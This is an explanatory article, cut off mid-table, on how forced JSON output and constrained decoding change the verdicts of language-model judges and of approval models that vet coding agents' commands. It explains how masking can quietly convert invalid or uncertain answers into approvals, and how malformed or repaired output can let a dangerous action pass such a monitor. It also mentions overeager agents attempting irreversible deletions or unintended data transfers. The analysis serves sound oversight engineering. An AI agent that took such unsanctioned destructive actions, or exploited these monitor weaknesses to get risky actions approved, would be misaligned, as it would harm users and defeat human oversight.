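# Does forcing structured output change how well language model classifiers judge risk?

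## What does it mean to force a model's verdict into a structure?

A model classifier is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, that assigns a label or a score to an input. The input might be a forum post that may break the rules, an essay, or a command that a program is about to run. When the input is another model's output, the classifier is usually called a judge or a grader. In their survey *LLMs-as-Judges*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) describe a judge as a function that takes an item and some criteria, sometimes with a reference answer, and returns a score, a ranking or a label, sometimes with an explanation and suggestions for improvement. The verdict is the label, score or decision that the classifier returns.

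An approval model is a model classifier whose verdict decides whether an action goes ahead, rather than only being recorded. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes one in Codex, the company's coding agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself by running commands and editing files. Codex works in a sandbox, which limits the files it can change and its access to the network. To go beyond those limits, it has to file a request. A separate reviewer model then approves or denies the request and returns a rationale, without a person needing to look.

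Because a program reads this kind of verdict, developers usually require structured output, meaning output in a fixed machine-readable form. The most common form is JSON, a text format that stores data as named fields with values. Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025), which announced the feature for its Claude models, promised answers in the required form "without any impact to model performance". Some later experiments found that structured output did harm performance, but their results differ on the cause.

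### A request to force-push

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to tidy up the history of a project. The project uses Git, the standard system for tracking versions of code, and several people work on the same branch, or line of development. After tidying, the agent asks to force-push, which would replace the shared copy of the branch with its own. If a colleague has added work in the meantime, that work would disappear from the shared copy. The same command is routine on a private branch, so the right verdict depends on who uses the branch and what the programmer asked for.

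The approval model returns this object:

```json
{
  "rationale": "The command overwrites a branch that other people use. The user asked for a tidier history but did not mention replacing the shared copy.",
  "risk_level": "high",
  "decision": "deny"
}
```

A schema specifies the fields of such an object, along with their types, order and allowed values. Here `risk_level` can be low, medium, high or critical, and `decision` can be approve or deny.

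The example is invented, but it resembles real systems. *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI* (2026), a third-party guide, lists a status, a risk level with the same four values, a rating of how far the user authorised the action, and a rationale. The risk level can determine whether an action runs. Under OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, low-risk and medium-risk actions can proceed when policy allows them, high-risk actions need enough authorisation from the user, and critical-risk actions never run.

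### How a language model writes a verdict

A traditional classifier computes a number for each label in a fixed list, whereas a language model writes its label as part of the text it produces. It works in tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is often one token, and a rare word may take several. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks either the most probable token or a random one in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again.

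Each probability depends on the prompt and on all the tokens written so far. For an output of n tokens,

p(x₁, …, xₙ | prompt) = p(x₁ | prompt) × p(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × … × p(xₙ | prompt, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

In the force-push example, once the model has written everything up to the opening quotation mark of the `decision` value, the next token or two determine the classification. Say the model gives a probability of 0.70 to "deny", 0.25 to "approve" and 0.05 to everything else, including words like "unsure". These probabilities depend on the rationale the model has already written, and a rationale that mentions the colleagues makes "deny" more likely. If the schema put `decision` first, the model would write its decision before the rationale, so the rationale could not affect it.

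### Degrees of forcing

The loosest arrangement is to let the model write free text and have a program search it afterwards for a word such as "deny". This doesn't restrict how the model writes its answer, but the search can misread the verdict, because "I see no reason to deny this" also contains the word. Parsing errors can also be mistaken for errors of judgement. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) first scored mathematics answers with pattern matching and found that it missed correct answers wrapped in unfamiliar markup, which made structured output look worse than it was. When they switched to a language model as the scorer, the measured loss shrank.

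A format request is an instruction in the prompt to answer in a particular form, with nothing to enforce it. How well this works depends on the model. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024), gpt-4-0613 matched complex schemas less than 40% of the time in the company's tests, while a newer GPT-4o model trained specifically on schemas reached 93%.

JSON mode guarantees only that the output is valid JSON. An answer with a single field, "opinion", set to "seems risky" would pass, but a program built around the three fields above couldn't use it. The developer still has to ask for JSON in the prompt. Otherwise, according to OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* guide, the model may produce whitespace until it hits the length limit.

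Schema-constrained decoding goes further by blocking, at each step, every token that would break the schema, so the `risk_level` field can only contain one of the four allowed values. *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for extracting data from documents, notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all do this by compiling the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that determines which tokens are valid next. With constrained decoding, OpenAI's 93% rose to 100%. In the force-push example, the 0.05 that the model had placed on "unsure" and similar answers must now go to "approve" or "deny".

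This guarantee can fail if the model refuses to answer for safety reasons or reaches the length limit in the middle of the object. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* documentation adds that an allowed value can come back with different capitalisation without an error.

A forced function call is another way to get the object. In function calling, the developer describes functions that the model may call, and the model writes a function's name and its arguments. A developer who wants a verdict can define a function called, say, `submit_verdict` and require the model to call it. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes a strict setting in which the software uses the same token blocking to make the arguments match the schema. Without that setting, the arguments may lack a field or contain a value of the wrong type.

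The strictest structure limits the model to a single label token, which is its verdict. Anthropic uses this as the first stage of a classifier that vets its agent's actions before they run. "Yes" blocks the action and "no" allows it. Only flagged actions go on to a second stage, where the model reasons in writing. Most actions clear the first stage, so most of the classifier's verdicts come with no written reasoning.

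### What engineers gain

The most obvious benefit of enforcing a structure is fewer malformed answers. Without enforcement, Anthropic warns, developers run into invalid syntax, missing fields, inconsistent types, and the retries needed to repair them. In an approval system, these errors can also block harmless actions. Codex fails closed, treating a review it cannot parse as a refusal, so a stray comma can stop a harmless command from running. A comparison between two formats that leaves out unparseable answers will therefore make the looser format look better than it is.

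Structure also makes records usable. *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI* reports that Codex's reviewer used to mix its reasons into conversational text, and other programs could not extract them. Separate fields let an auditor find every high-risk approval from last month. They also let software act on the verdict immediately. Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (2025) points to systems in which one agent's output becomes the next agent's formatted input.

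Forcing a verdict into a structure does not make it correct. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tested 21 models on extracting information from several kinds of source. Every model produced valid JSON more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values correct. Judging risk differs from extraction because there may be no passage to copy the answer from, but an approval model can likewise return valid JSON while approving a command it should have rejected.

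### Accuracy, calibration and consistency

Changing the output format could affect the accuracy, calibration and consistency of a classifier's verdicts. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct. Calibration is how closely the classifier's probabilities match actual frequencies. If it is well calibrated, about a fifth of the requests to which it assigns a 20% chance of harm will turn out to be harmful. Consistency is whether the classifier returns the same verdict when a request is repeated or reworded in ways that should not matter.

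A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. A model that approves everything is perfectly consistent but catches no dangerous requests. If one request in a hundred is dangerous, a model that assigns a 1% risk to every request is well calibrated overall but useless for deciding which one to stop.

Accuracy is a weak measure here because dangerous requests are rare. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot of Codex inside OpenAI in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed in the sandbox. The other 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that human users of its coding agent also accept 97% of permission prompts. The company suspects that many of them click through without reading, so approval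 rates are only a rough guide to how much danger there is.

Now take 1,000 invented requests, of which 10 are dangerous:

| | Model denies | Model approves | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dangerous requests | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless requests | 20 | 970 | 990 |

The model is right 978 times, so its accuracy is 97.8%. A program that approved every request without reading it would score 99.0%.

The useful rates are each calculated from a single row. The false negative rate is the share of dangerous cases the model lets through, here 2 out of 10, or 20%. Recall is the share it catches, here 80%, so recall and the false negative rate always add up to 100%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases the model blocks, here 20 out of 990, or about 2%.

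Suppose a new schema makes the same model more lenient, so that it denies 6 of the dangerous requests and 8 of the harmless ones. Accuracy rises to 98.8%, so anyone who looked only at accuracy would adopt the new schema, even though the false negative rate doubles to 40%.

Rarity also makes the damage hard to measure, since with ten dangerous cases a single changed verdict moves recall by ten points. OpenAI's ordinary traffic contains too few dangerous actions to measure recall, so Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic cases. Their reviewer caught 90.3% of the cases in which an overeager agent was about to take an action such as an irreversible deletion or an unintended data transfer. Most experiments on output format report accuracy on mathematics or general knowledge, where errors differ less in seriousness. A reader can't tell from a two-point drop in that accuracy whether an approval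 model would block more harmless commands or let more dangerous ones through.

### Four changes that travel together

A developer who replaces a free-text reviewer with the three-field object above has probably made four changes at once. The prompt now specifies JSON, and the decoder enforces it. The model has to choose a risk level on a four-point scale instead of answering yes or no, and it has a short rationale field for its reasoning instead of a full page. If the verdicts change, any of these could be the reason.

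Asking for a format and enforcing it are the easiest pair to confuse, partly because commercial services bundle them. When a developer switches on structured output, Anthropic automatically adds a prompt instruction that explains the expected format, so comparing results with the feature on and off tests both changes together. Lee and colleagues separated them by running the same format-requesting prompt with and without token blocking. In the open-weight models they tested (those whose parameters anyone can download), the request alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcement lowered it by another 1.6.

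*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) drew the same distinction and found the opposite. Asking for JSON changed accuracy by between -5.7 and +3.4 points, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on one model, 4.4 on another (a noisy estimate) and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. The relative size of the two effects seems to depend heavily on the model, so a figure for "the effect of JSON" that combines them is hard to apply elsewhere.

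When a required structure changes the question, the change is harder to notice because it looks like formatting. A reviewer that must choose among low, medium, high and critical draws three boundaries that a yes-or-no reviewer doesn't. If it then denies the force-push more often, the cause may be the extra question, and asking for the same four levels in plain text might have had the same effect.

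Finally, forcing a structure can change how much room the model has to reason. A model can reason in free text before the structured part begins, in a reasoning field inside the schema, or in hidden reasoning, which some models generate before their visible output. A format may remove one of these and leave the others. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) compared a schema that has a field for step-by-step thinking with free reasoning that ends when the JSON starts. However, Anthropic warns that a field asking for the model's step-by-step reasoning can trigger a refusal, and advises asking for a short explanation instead.

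In *Constrained Decoding* (2026), models first reasoned freely about a letter puzzle, then that reasoning stayed fixed while the form of the final answer varied. All six models did better with constrained JSON than with unconstrained plain text. Qwen3.5-9B, for instance, scored 91.6% against 86.8%, though for some of the others the gap was well within the reported spread. The gain may not carry over to risk, because a letter puzzle has one checkable answer and the force-push does not. The design would carry over, since an experimenter could give an approval model one fixed passage of reasoning about the branch and vary only the form of the verdict.

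It is also easy to attribute a bad result to the schema when something else caused it. In an early run for *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a Qwen model's accuracy was an implausible 0.272 because its reasoning had been running into a length limit, not because of the schema.

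## What does constrained decoding do to a verdict?

Constrained decoding leaves the model itself alone and edits the token probabilities that it produces at each step. The software sets the probability of each forbidden token to zero (masking) and scales up the others until they add up to one again (renormalising). Write p(v) for the model's probability of token v, and A for the set of tokens that the schema allows at that point. The software picks the next token from

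q(v) = p(v) / Z if v is in A, and q(v) = 0 otherwise,

where Z is the sum of p(v) over the tokens in A. In other words, Z is the share of the model's probability that fell on allowed tokens.

Suppose the approval model gets the same force-push request but cannot see who else uses the branch. After writing its rationale, it reaches the `decision` field, where it gives "approve" a probability of 0.30, "deny" 0.20 and everything else 0.50. Much of that 0.50 might go to words such as "unsure" or "ask". The schema allows only "approve" and "deny", so Z = 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50, and dividing by Z gives 0.60 for "approve" and 0.40 for "deny".

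Constrained decoding keeps the three-to-two ratio between the two labels but discards Z, the total probability the model put on them. A model that had put 0.60 on "approve" and 0.40 on "deny" from the start would return each verdict just as often, and so would a model that had put 0.006 and 0.004 on them and 0.99 on "unsure". Unless the rationale mentions the doubt, an auditor who reads the finished objects can't tell these models apart. A developer with access to the token probabilities can preserve the difference by recording Z with each verdict.

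*Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (Le, 2026) gives a limit on how far a mask can shift results. For any score that runs from 0 to 1 and gives zero to invalid output, the averages with and without the mask differ by at most √(D/2), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For a single masked token, D equals ln(1/Z), where Z is the probability the model puts on allowed tokens before masking. If Z is 0.99, the average score can move by at most 0.07. If Z is 0.50, the limit is 0.59, which rules out very little. Masking therefore has little effect on requests where the model was almost certain to pick an allowed label anyway, but it can matter a great deal on unusual requests where the model puts much of its probability on disallowed tokens.

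### A proof that masking cannot hurt

*Constrained Decoding*, the source of the letter-puzzle experiment, also contains a proof that masking never makes the correct answer less likely. Fix the prompt and the reasoning that the model has already written, and let the correct answer be the tokens s₁, …, s_T. Without a mask, the model writes that answer with probability

P(correct) = p(s₁) × p(s₂) × … × p(s_T),

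where each factor depends on the tokens before it. Now switch the mask on. If the schema allows the correct answer, the mask never removes any of its tokens, and the only change is that renormalising divides each factor by the Z of its step:

P_mask(correct) = P(correct) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T).

No Z can be greater than 1, so the probability of the correct answer cannot fall. It rises if the mask removes any probability at any step in generating that answer, and otherwise stays the same. If "deny" is the right verdict on the force-push, its probability rises from 0.20 to 0.40. The probability also cannot fall when the software always takes the most probable token instead of drawing at random, because an allowed token that is the most probable in the whole vocabulary is also the most probable among the allowed tokens.

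The algebra is correct and applies to risk verdicts as much as to letter puzzles, but it is limited by the factors it holds fixed.

The comparison uses the same prompt in both runs, so it doesn't measure the effect of asking the model for a format. It therefore doesn't cover turning on Anthropic's structured outputs, which also changes the prompt.

It also holds the reasoning fixed, but in the three-field object the rationale is inside the JSON, so the mask applies while the model writes it. For instance, a JSON string can't contain a raw line break, so a model that was about to start a new paragraph has to continue some other way, and the rest of the rationale may change as a result. *Constrained Decoding* treats this case separately and concludes that accuracy can rise or fall when a constraint keeps some good lines of reasoning and removes others. Hidden reasoning largely avoids the problem.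 Anthropic says its grammars apply only to the model's direct output, not its thinking.

The guarantee also requires the schema to allow the correct answer in every form that the scorer would accept. Models often wrap JSON in a Markdown code fence, a pair of markers that display text as code. If a developer's program would have accepted a fenced object but the grammar forbids the fence, the mask removes some correct answers and the guarantee no longer holds. The failure can be worse with risk verdicts. The best answer to the force-push may be "approve once the colleague's work is merged", but no field in the schema can hold that as a decision, so the mask reduces its probability to zero.

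These conditions explain how the theorem can be true even though Lee and colleagues measured an average loss of 1.6 points from enforcement. Lee and colleagues kept the prompt fixed, but their models reasoned inside the structured output, so the mask could alter the reasoning. They also tried to recover an answer from any output that failed to parse, so a malformed output could still count as correct.

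### What the proof counts as an error

In the theorem, an invalid answer counts as wrong. But an approval system that fails closed refuses the request when the answer is invalid, which is the right outcome if the request is dangerous.

Suppose the force-push would destroy a colleague's work. Without the mask, the system blocks it 70% of the time: 20% because the model writes "deny" and 50% because the model writes something the program can't use. With the mask, the system blocks it 40% of the time. The mask doubles accuracy as the theorem defines it, from 0.20 to 0.40, but it also doubles the chance that the damaging command runs, from 0.30 to 0.60.

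The same algebra applies to every allowed answer, so masking never makes "approve" less likely either. If a system fails closed, and the prompt and reasoning stay the same, adding a mask can therefore only raise the false negative rate and lower the false positive rate, or leave either unchanged. That tradeoff may be worthwhile, since nearly all requests are harmless and blocking them over a stray word is a nuisance. But a benchmark that reports a single accuracy figure shows the gain without showing any increase in false negatives.

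The size of the tradeoff depends on how often the model would have written something invalid. Current models may rarely do so when the labels are simple. *Constrained Decoding* tested four small Qwen models on film reviews and found that masking everything except "Positive" and "Negative" changed their accuracy by at most 0.2 points. But an approval model probably writes something other than an allowed label more often on unclear requests than on clear ones, and an average over easy cases would hide that.

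### Labels of more than one token

So far we have treated each label as a single token. Labels that span several tokens create a different problem, because the mask works one token at a time.

Suppose a schema allows two decisions, "deny" and "approve_with_limits". At the start of the field, the model gives "deny" a probability of 0.4 and "approve" 0.6. After "approve", it gives "_with_limits" a probability of 0.1, and the remaining 0.9 goes to continuations that the schema forbids. Both first tokens can begin an allowed label, so the mask removes neither, and the software picks "approve" with probability 0.6. The schema then allows only "_with_limits", so the software writes it despite its low probability.

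The alternative is to compare only the probabilities of the complete labels. The model writes "approve_with_limits" with probability 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and "deny" with probability 0.4. Conditioning on a valid output means dividing each probability by their sum, 0.46.

| | No mask | Conditioning on valid strings | Token-by-token mask |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "deny" | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| "approve_with_limits" | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
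| Invalid output | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |

In a system that fails closed, the action would run 6% of the time without a mask and 60% of the time with one. Nearly all of the difference comes from invalid answers that the software completed into valid approvals. This doesn't contradict the theorem. If "deny" is correct, the mask leaves its probability unchanged at 0.40 but makes the wrong answer ten times as likely.

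Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, analysed this distortion and gave the task of avoiding it the name in their title. Their target is the model's own distribution, restricted to valid strings:

Q(w) = P(w) / (sum of P over all valid strings), for every valid string w.

To sample from Q one token at a time, the software needs the probability, for each possible next token, that the model would produce a valid string if it continued without constraints. Park and colleagues call this the expected future grammaticality, c. The exact rule then picks each token in proportion to p(v) × c(v). In the example, c is 1 for "deny" and 0.1 for "approve", so the weights are 0.40 and 0.06. Ordinary masking amounts to using c = 1 for every token that could still lead to a valid string, however improbably.

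They demonstrated the effect with a toy task. When asked for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, Mixtral-8x7B produced one about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that allowed only 00000 or any five-digit string starting with 1. Masking the tokens that the grammar disallowed cut the share ending in 1 to 30%. The model gave 0 and 1 about equal probability as the first digit, and once it had written a 0, the grammar allowed only more zeros. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) works through the same grammar for a model that gives all 17 valid strings equal probability. The string 00000 should then appear one time in 17, but masking produces it half the time.

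Whether 0.13 or 0.60 better represents the model's verdict depends on what the missing 90% contained. If the model was going to write "approve_if_user_confirms", the mask replaced that condition with a weaker one, and the mostly negative result of 0.13 looks more accurate. If it was going to write plain "approve", the model favoured approval by 0.6 to 0.4, but conditioning on valid strings would produce a denial 87% of the time. Grammar-aligned decoding preserves the model's relative probabilities over the allowed strings, but it can't compensate for a schema that left out the string the model was most likely to write.

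Short labels can have the same problem. If the schema allows only "approve" and "deny", and the model starts writing "approve_if_backed_up", the mask forces a closing quotation mark after "approve", which turns a conditional approval into an unconditional one.

### Ways to correct the distortion

The simplest exact method is rejection sampling. The software lets the model write freely, discards invalid outputs and repeats until one is valid. In the example, 46% of outputs are valid, so this takes a little over two attempts on average. For long outputs under strict grammars, it can take too many attempts to be practical.

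Park and colleagues proposed a method that starts as ordinary masking and learns from its own samples. Each time it produces a string, it records how much probability the mask removed along the way and uses that record to lower its estimates of c. After one pass through "approve", the estimates would account for the 90% of continuations that are illegal, and the next sample would follow the correct odds of 0.87 to 0.13. However, the first sample is no better than masking, and an approval model normally returns a single verdict for each request. The record can't be reused for the next request because the prompt and probabilities are different.

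The method also slows down when a model spreads its probability over many invalid strings, because it must find each error before excluding it. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) notes that the method then performs much like rejection sampling. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) instead uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that approach a target distribution through many small random changes.

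Most of these methods exist because computer programs and long documents have too many valid forms to list, but a verdict may have only two or four. A developer with access to the model's probabilities can compute the probability of each complete label, including its closing quotation mark, and divide by the total. This gives the exact distribution over the allowed labels without sampling. An even easier solution is to choose labels that don't begin with the same word as another plausible answer. For example, "deny" and "approve_with_limits" are a poor pair because most ways to approve something start with "approve".

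Park and colleagues tested their method on writing programs and parsing sentences, but not on verdicts. In those tasks, it often produced outputs that were more probable under the model. The same arithmetic applies to any label, but the size of the effect depends on the label set and has to be measured for each one.

### Two tokens that look like one word

A schema specifies text, but the model assigns probabilities to tokens, and the same word can correspond to more than one token. Many vocabularies have two versions of a common word, one that includes the space before it and one that doesn't. *Say Anything but This* (2026) gives the example of "February", whose two versions have separate token numbers and internal representations.

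If the grammar lists only one version, the mask throws away the probability on the other. Suppose a model answers in plain text after a colon, with these probabilities:

| | With leading space | Without leading space | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "deny" | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| "approve" | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

The remaining 0.35 goes to other words. When the versions of each word are added together, denial is more than twice as likely as approval. A grammar that allows only the versions without a space keeps 0.10 for denial and 0.15 for approval. After renormalising, approval becomes more likely, at 0.60 to 0.40.

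The numbers are invented, but Hamilton and Mimno (2025), in *Lost in Space*, found that such details do affect classification. They tested eight open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma, Phi and Qwen families on 4,000 problems. In half the problems, the models rated how similar two pieces of text were. In the rest, they judged whether two questions were duplicates or, in a dataset called ToxicChat, whether a conversation was toxic. A grammar restricted each answer to a short label or number. For example, on a scale from 1 to 5, Llama 3.1 8B rated the similarity of "train" and "underground" as either 3 or 5, depending on whether the allowed digits came with a space.

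Spearman's rank correlation measures agreement with the human labels here. It is 1 when the model and the humans put all the cases in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. A leading space raised the correlation by 0.14 for Llama, 0.13 for Qwen, 0.096 for Gemma and only 0.034 for Phi. Putting a newline before the answer also helped the first three families, by as much as 0.39 for Gemma, and once the newline was there the space no longer made a significant difference. Phi did worse with the newline.

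Hamilton and Mimno suspect that the models have learned the versions with a space better than the versions without one. In a large sample of web text, the versions with a space appeared 2.5 to 2.7 times as often under the Llama, Gemma and Qwen vocabularies, but only 1.66 times as often under Phi's. The two versions of a word are also related but far from interchangeable. In Llama 3.1 8B, their internal vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.369, where 1 means that they point the same way, compared with 0.016 for random pairs of tokens. Hamilton and Mimno consider better learning a plausible explanation but say that they have not shown cause and effect.

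This study uses ToxicChat, which makes it more relevant to risk than most work on output formats, but the reported gains are averages that mix toxicity with text similarity. The models date from 2024 and answered without reasoning first. In JSON, a label also comes right after a quotation mark, where ordinary text has no space, so the version without a space may be the usual one there. Adding spaces to a JSON schema based on these results would be a mistake. The results are a better reason to check the probabilities before masking, to see whether a label has lost a large share of its probability to another spelling of itself.

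The choice between numbers and words had a larger effect. Asking for quantities as English words ("seven" instead of "7") lowered the correlation in all four families, by 0.12 to 0.41. On average, numbers between 0 and 1 agreed with the human labels better than yes-or-no answers did (about 0.5 versus 0.3). Part of that gap exists because half the problems had graded human ratings, and yes-or-no answers can't reproduce a fine-grained order.

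### When no allowed value fits

In the force-push example, half the model's probability was on outputs the schema didn't allow. An obvious remedy is to add a third value, such as "escalate", which passes the request to a person.

Adding an "escalate" option to the schema alone may achieve little. If the model put most of the probability outside "approve" and "deny" on "unsure" and only 0.01 on "escalate", the mask gives 0.59 to "approve", 0.39 to "deny" and 0.02 to "escalate". A mask doesn't transfer a blocked word's probability to an allowed word that means the same. *Constrained Decoding* reports a consistent result from a film-review test. When the prompt asked for "Positive" or "Negative" but the mask allowed only substitutes such as "Favorable" and "Disappointing", the models' accuracy fell by between 5.6 and 9.2 points. So the prompt also has to name the new option and explain when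 to use it, which may change all three probabilities.

OpenAI warns in its documentation that the model always tries to follow the schema, so it may make up values if the input has nothing to do with the schema. The company advises developers to say in the prompt what the model should return in such cases, such as empty values or a set sentence. Its service requires every field to be present, but developers can let a field hold either a normal value or null, which is JSON's marker for no value. Anthropic also lets developers allow null. An approval model could then return null for `decision`, provided that the program reading it treats null as a refusal.

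Neither guide reports how an extra option affects accuracy, and for an approval model it could help or hurt. In the earlier table, the model denied 8 of 10 dangerous requests and approved 2. With the new option, it might deny 5 and escalate 5. If the person reviewing the escalations reads them carefully and stops all 5, recall rises from 80% to 100%. But users of Anthropic's coding agent accept 97% of permission prompts. If the reviewer approved these five at the same rate, almost all of them would run, and recall would drop to about 52%. An abstention option moves some decisions from the model to a person, so it helps only if that person judges them better than the model does. A test that counts every escalation as a catch will overstate the benefit.

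### Refusals and truncated verdicts

A refusal or a length limit can leave an approval system with no verdict, so the program that reads the output has to detect both cases.

OpenAI returns the refusal in a separate field called `refusal`, which the developer's code has to check. In an example from the feature's launch, a refused request had the finish reason "stop", which also marks a normal, complete answer, so code that checked only the finish reason would have missed the refusal. Anthropic marks a refusal with the stop reason "refusal", but the web request still succeeds with status code 200, so a program that checks only for failed requests will not detect it.

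An approval model probably refuses more often than most classifiers do, because its inputs include material that triggers refusals, such as a command that looks like an attack. If so, refusals will cluster on the dangerous cases, and an evaluation that discards refusals as technical failures will lose some of its most important cases. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* advises developers to retry a refused request on another model. This is harmless enough for a chatbot, but in an approval system it means that a different classifier, with its own error rates, judges the requests that the usual one refused.

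When the output hits its length limit, OpenAI marks the response as incomplete and gives the limit as the reason. It uses a separate code, "content_filter", when its safety filter stops the output partway. For output that hits the length limit, Anthropic reports "max_tokens" and suggests retrying with a higher limit. Anthropic uses another stop reason when the prompt and response together fill the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle at once. An approval model could fill its window when an agent's history is very long.

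In the force-push schema the decision comes last, so a truncated object usually has no decision, and the program can detect that it is missing. Truncation becomes dangerous when the program repairs broken JSON, as some programs do, by closing whatever was left open. If the output stopped in the middle of "approve_with_limits", the repaired field could read "approve", and if the schema allows both values, the program would accept it as a full approval.

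The capitalisation of allowed values can vary even in a complete object, so Anthropic recommends ignoring case when comparing them. Code that blocks a command only when the decision is exactly "deny" would run the command if the decision were "Deny", null or missing. Code that runs the command only on an approval it recognises would not run it in any of these cases.

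## Does a required format make the model less accurate?

The proof about masking covers only part of the change from free text to JSON. The prompt also changes, and the model often has to reason inside the JSON instead of before it. Researchers have measured the combined effect since 2024, with results ranging from losses of more than 60 percentage points to gains of more than 10. Much of that spread comes from differences in schema length, output length limits and how researchers scored the answers.

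### The dispute of 2024

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on three reasoning tasks and four classification tasks. The reasoning tasks were GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems; the letter puzzle, in which the model joins the last letters of several names; and a task in which the model tracks objects as they change places. The paper compared free-text answers with answers produced in three other ways, which were requesting a format in the prompt, using JSON mode, and having the model answer freely and then convert its answer.

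When the GSM8K prompt specified a JSON object with a reasoning field and an answer field, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell from 76.0% to 49.3% and Claude 3 Haiku's fell from 86.5% to 23.4%. Gemini 1.5 Flash stayed at about 89%. Asking for JSON without specifying the fields lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy by about one point and did not lower Claude 3 Haiku's. Claude 3 Haiku's result depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, and 60% of its JSON answers on this task failed to parse, so broken syntax may account for much of its drop.

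On classification tasks, by contrast, JSON mode did about as well as free text and sometimes better. Gemini 1.5 Flash did much better in JSON mode on DDXPlus, where a model reads a patient's profile and picks one of 49 diseases. Tam and colleagues suggest that limiting the possible answers prevented mistakes in choosing one. That explanation works only if the schema lists the answers, because JSON mode alone guarantees only valid JSON.

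Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, disputed the reasoning results. He works at dottxt, a company that makes software for structured output, so he had a commercial interest in the answer. He found that one of the JSON-mode prompts told Llama 3 8B to use "the tool" without naming a tool, listing any fields or mentioning JSON, while the free-text prompt described the answer format. Kurt wrote a JSON prompt with named fields and a worked example, then reran the three reasoning tasks on the same model. Structured output scored slightly higher than free text on all three, with 78% against 77% on GSM8K, 77% against 73% on the letter puzzle, and 44% against 41% on the moving-objects task.

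The objection to the prompt is sound, but the rerun tested a narrower question than the original experiment did. On the letter puzzle, the model scored 73% with the JSON prompt alone and 77% when the format was also enforced, a difference of only six of the 150 questions. Because both scores came from the JSON prompt, they can't show how much accuracy the model loses when asked for JSON instead of free text.

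Kurt's more general point was that measured accuracy depends on how answers are extracted. He took one set of recorded free-text answers to the letter puzzle and extracted the final answers in three ways. Accuracy was 35% with a strict pattern, 57% with the language model that the original experiment used as a parser, and 61% with a more flexible set of patterns. The 26-point difference between the lowest and highest scores is as large as many of the format effects in dispute.

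Tam and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini, a newer model, with a strictly enforced schema, and the losses were much smaller. The model scored 91.7% on GSM8K with the schema and 94.6% in free text. With the schema, it also lost about a point on the moving objects task and gained three points on the letter puzzle.

### Losses that begin with the request

To find out which part of the change harms performance, Lee and colleagues tested ten models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles and writing, with output in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The schemas were simple, with one field for reasoning and one for the answer.

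The tests on the six open-weight models compared free text with structured output in 72 combinations of model, reasoning task and format. The difference was statistically significant in 39 of these, and in 36 of the 39 it already appeared when the format was only requested. In the other three, accuracy fell only when the format was enforced. Enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2% but did not restore accuracy, which was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% with the format only requested and 55.7% with it enforced.

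Asking for a format could lower accuracy by changing how much the model writes. Lee and colleagues found that 71% of structured outputs were shorter than the free-text answer to the same question. Correct answers became wrong most often when the format had shortened or lengthened the response the most, with rates above 40% at the extremes. This fits the idea that a model asked for JSON leaves out steps it would otherwise have written. However, each model answered each question only once per condition, with random sampling, so some answers would also have changed between two free-text runs.

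The commercial models did better. When asked for a structured format, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and the newer GPT-5.4 nano gained between 1.2 and 2.5 points on average, though GPT-5 nano lost 5.2. When the software enforced XML, GPT-5.4 nano's mathematics accuracy fell by 59 points because it filled the answer field with placeholders, such as a promise to solve the problem. Enforced JSON caused no such drop. Lee and colleagues think the model's training in structured output had concentrated on JSON, which is a reason for developers to prefer the format a model has been trained on most.

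Some of the gains came from correcting weaknesses in free-text answers. When Olmo 3.1 32B could write freely, it guessed at 16% of the logic puzzles without reasoning. Requiring a reasoning field stopped this. A required rationale might similarly help an approval model that tends to return only "deny".

### Longer schemas

A JSON prompt usually contains more instructions than a free-text prompt, so a loss of accuracy could come from the instructions instead of the format. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) separated the two with a prose control. A long JSON schema required the model to restate the problem, list the known values, choose an approach, solve the problem step by step with checks, and give the answer. The prose prompt required the same things but let the model write them as ordinary text. A third prompt was just one or two sentences telling the model to think step by step.

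On 100 mathematics problems of the hardest level in their collection, accuracy was as follows:

| | Short prompt, free text | Detailed prompt, free text | Long JSON schema |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

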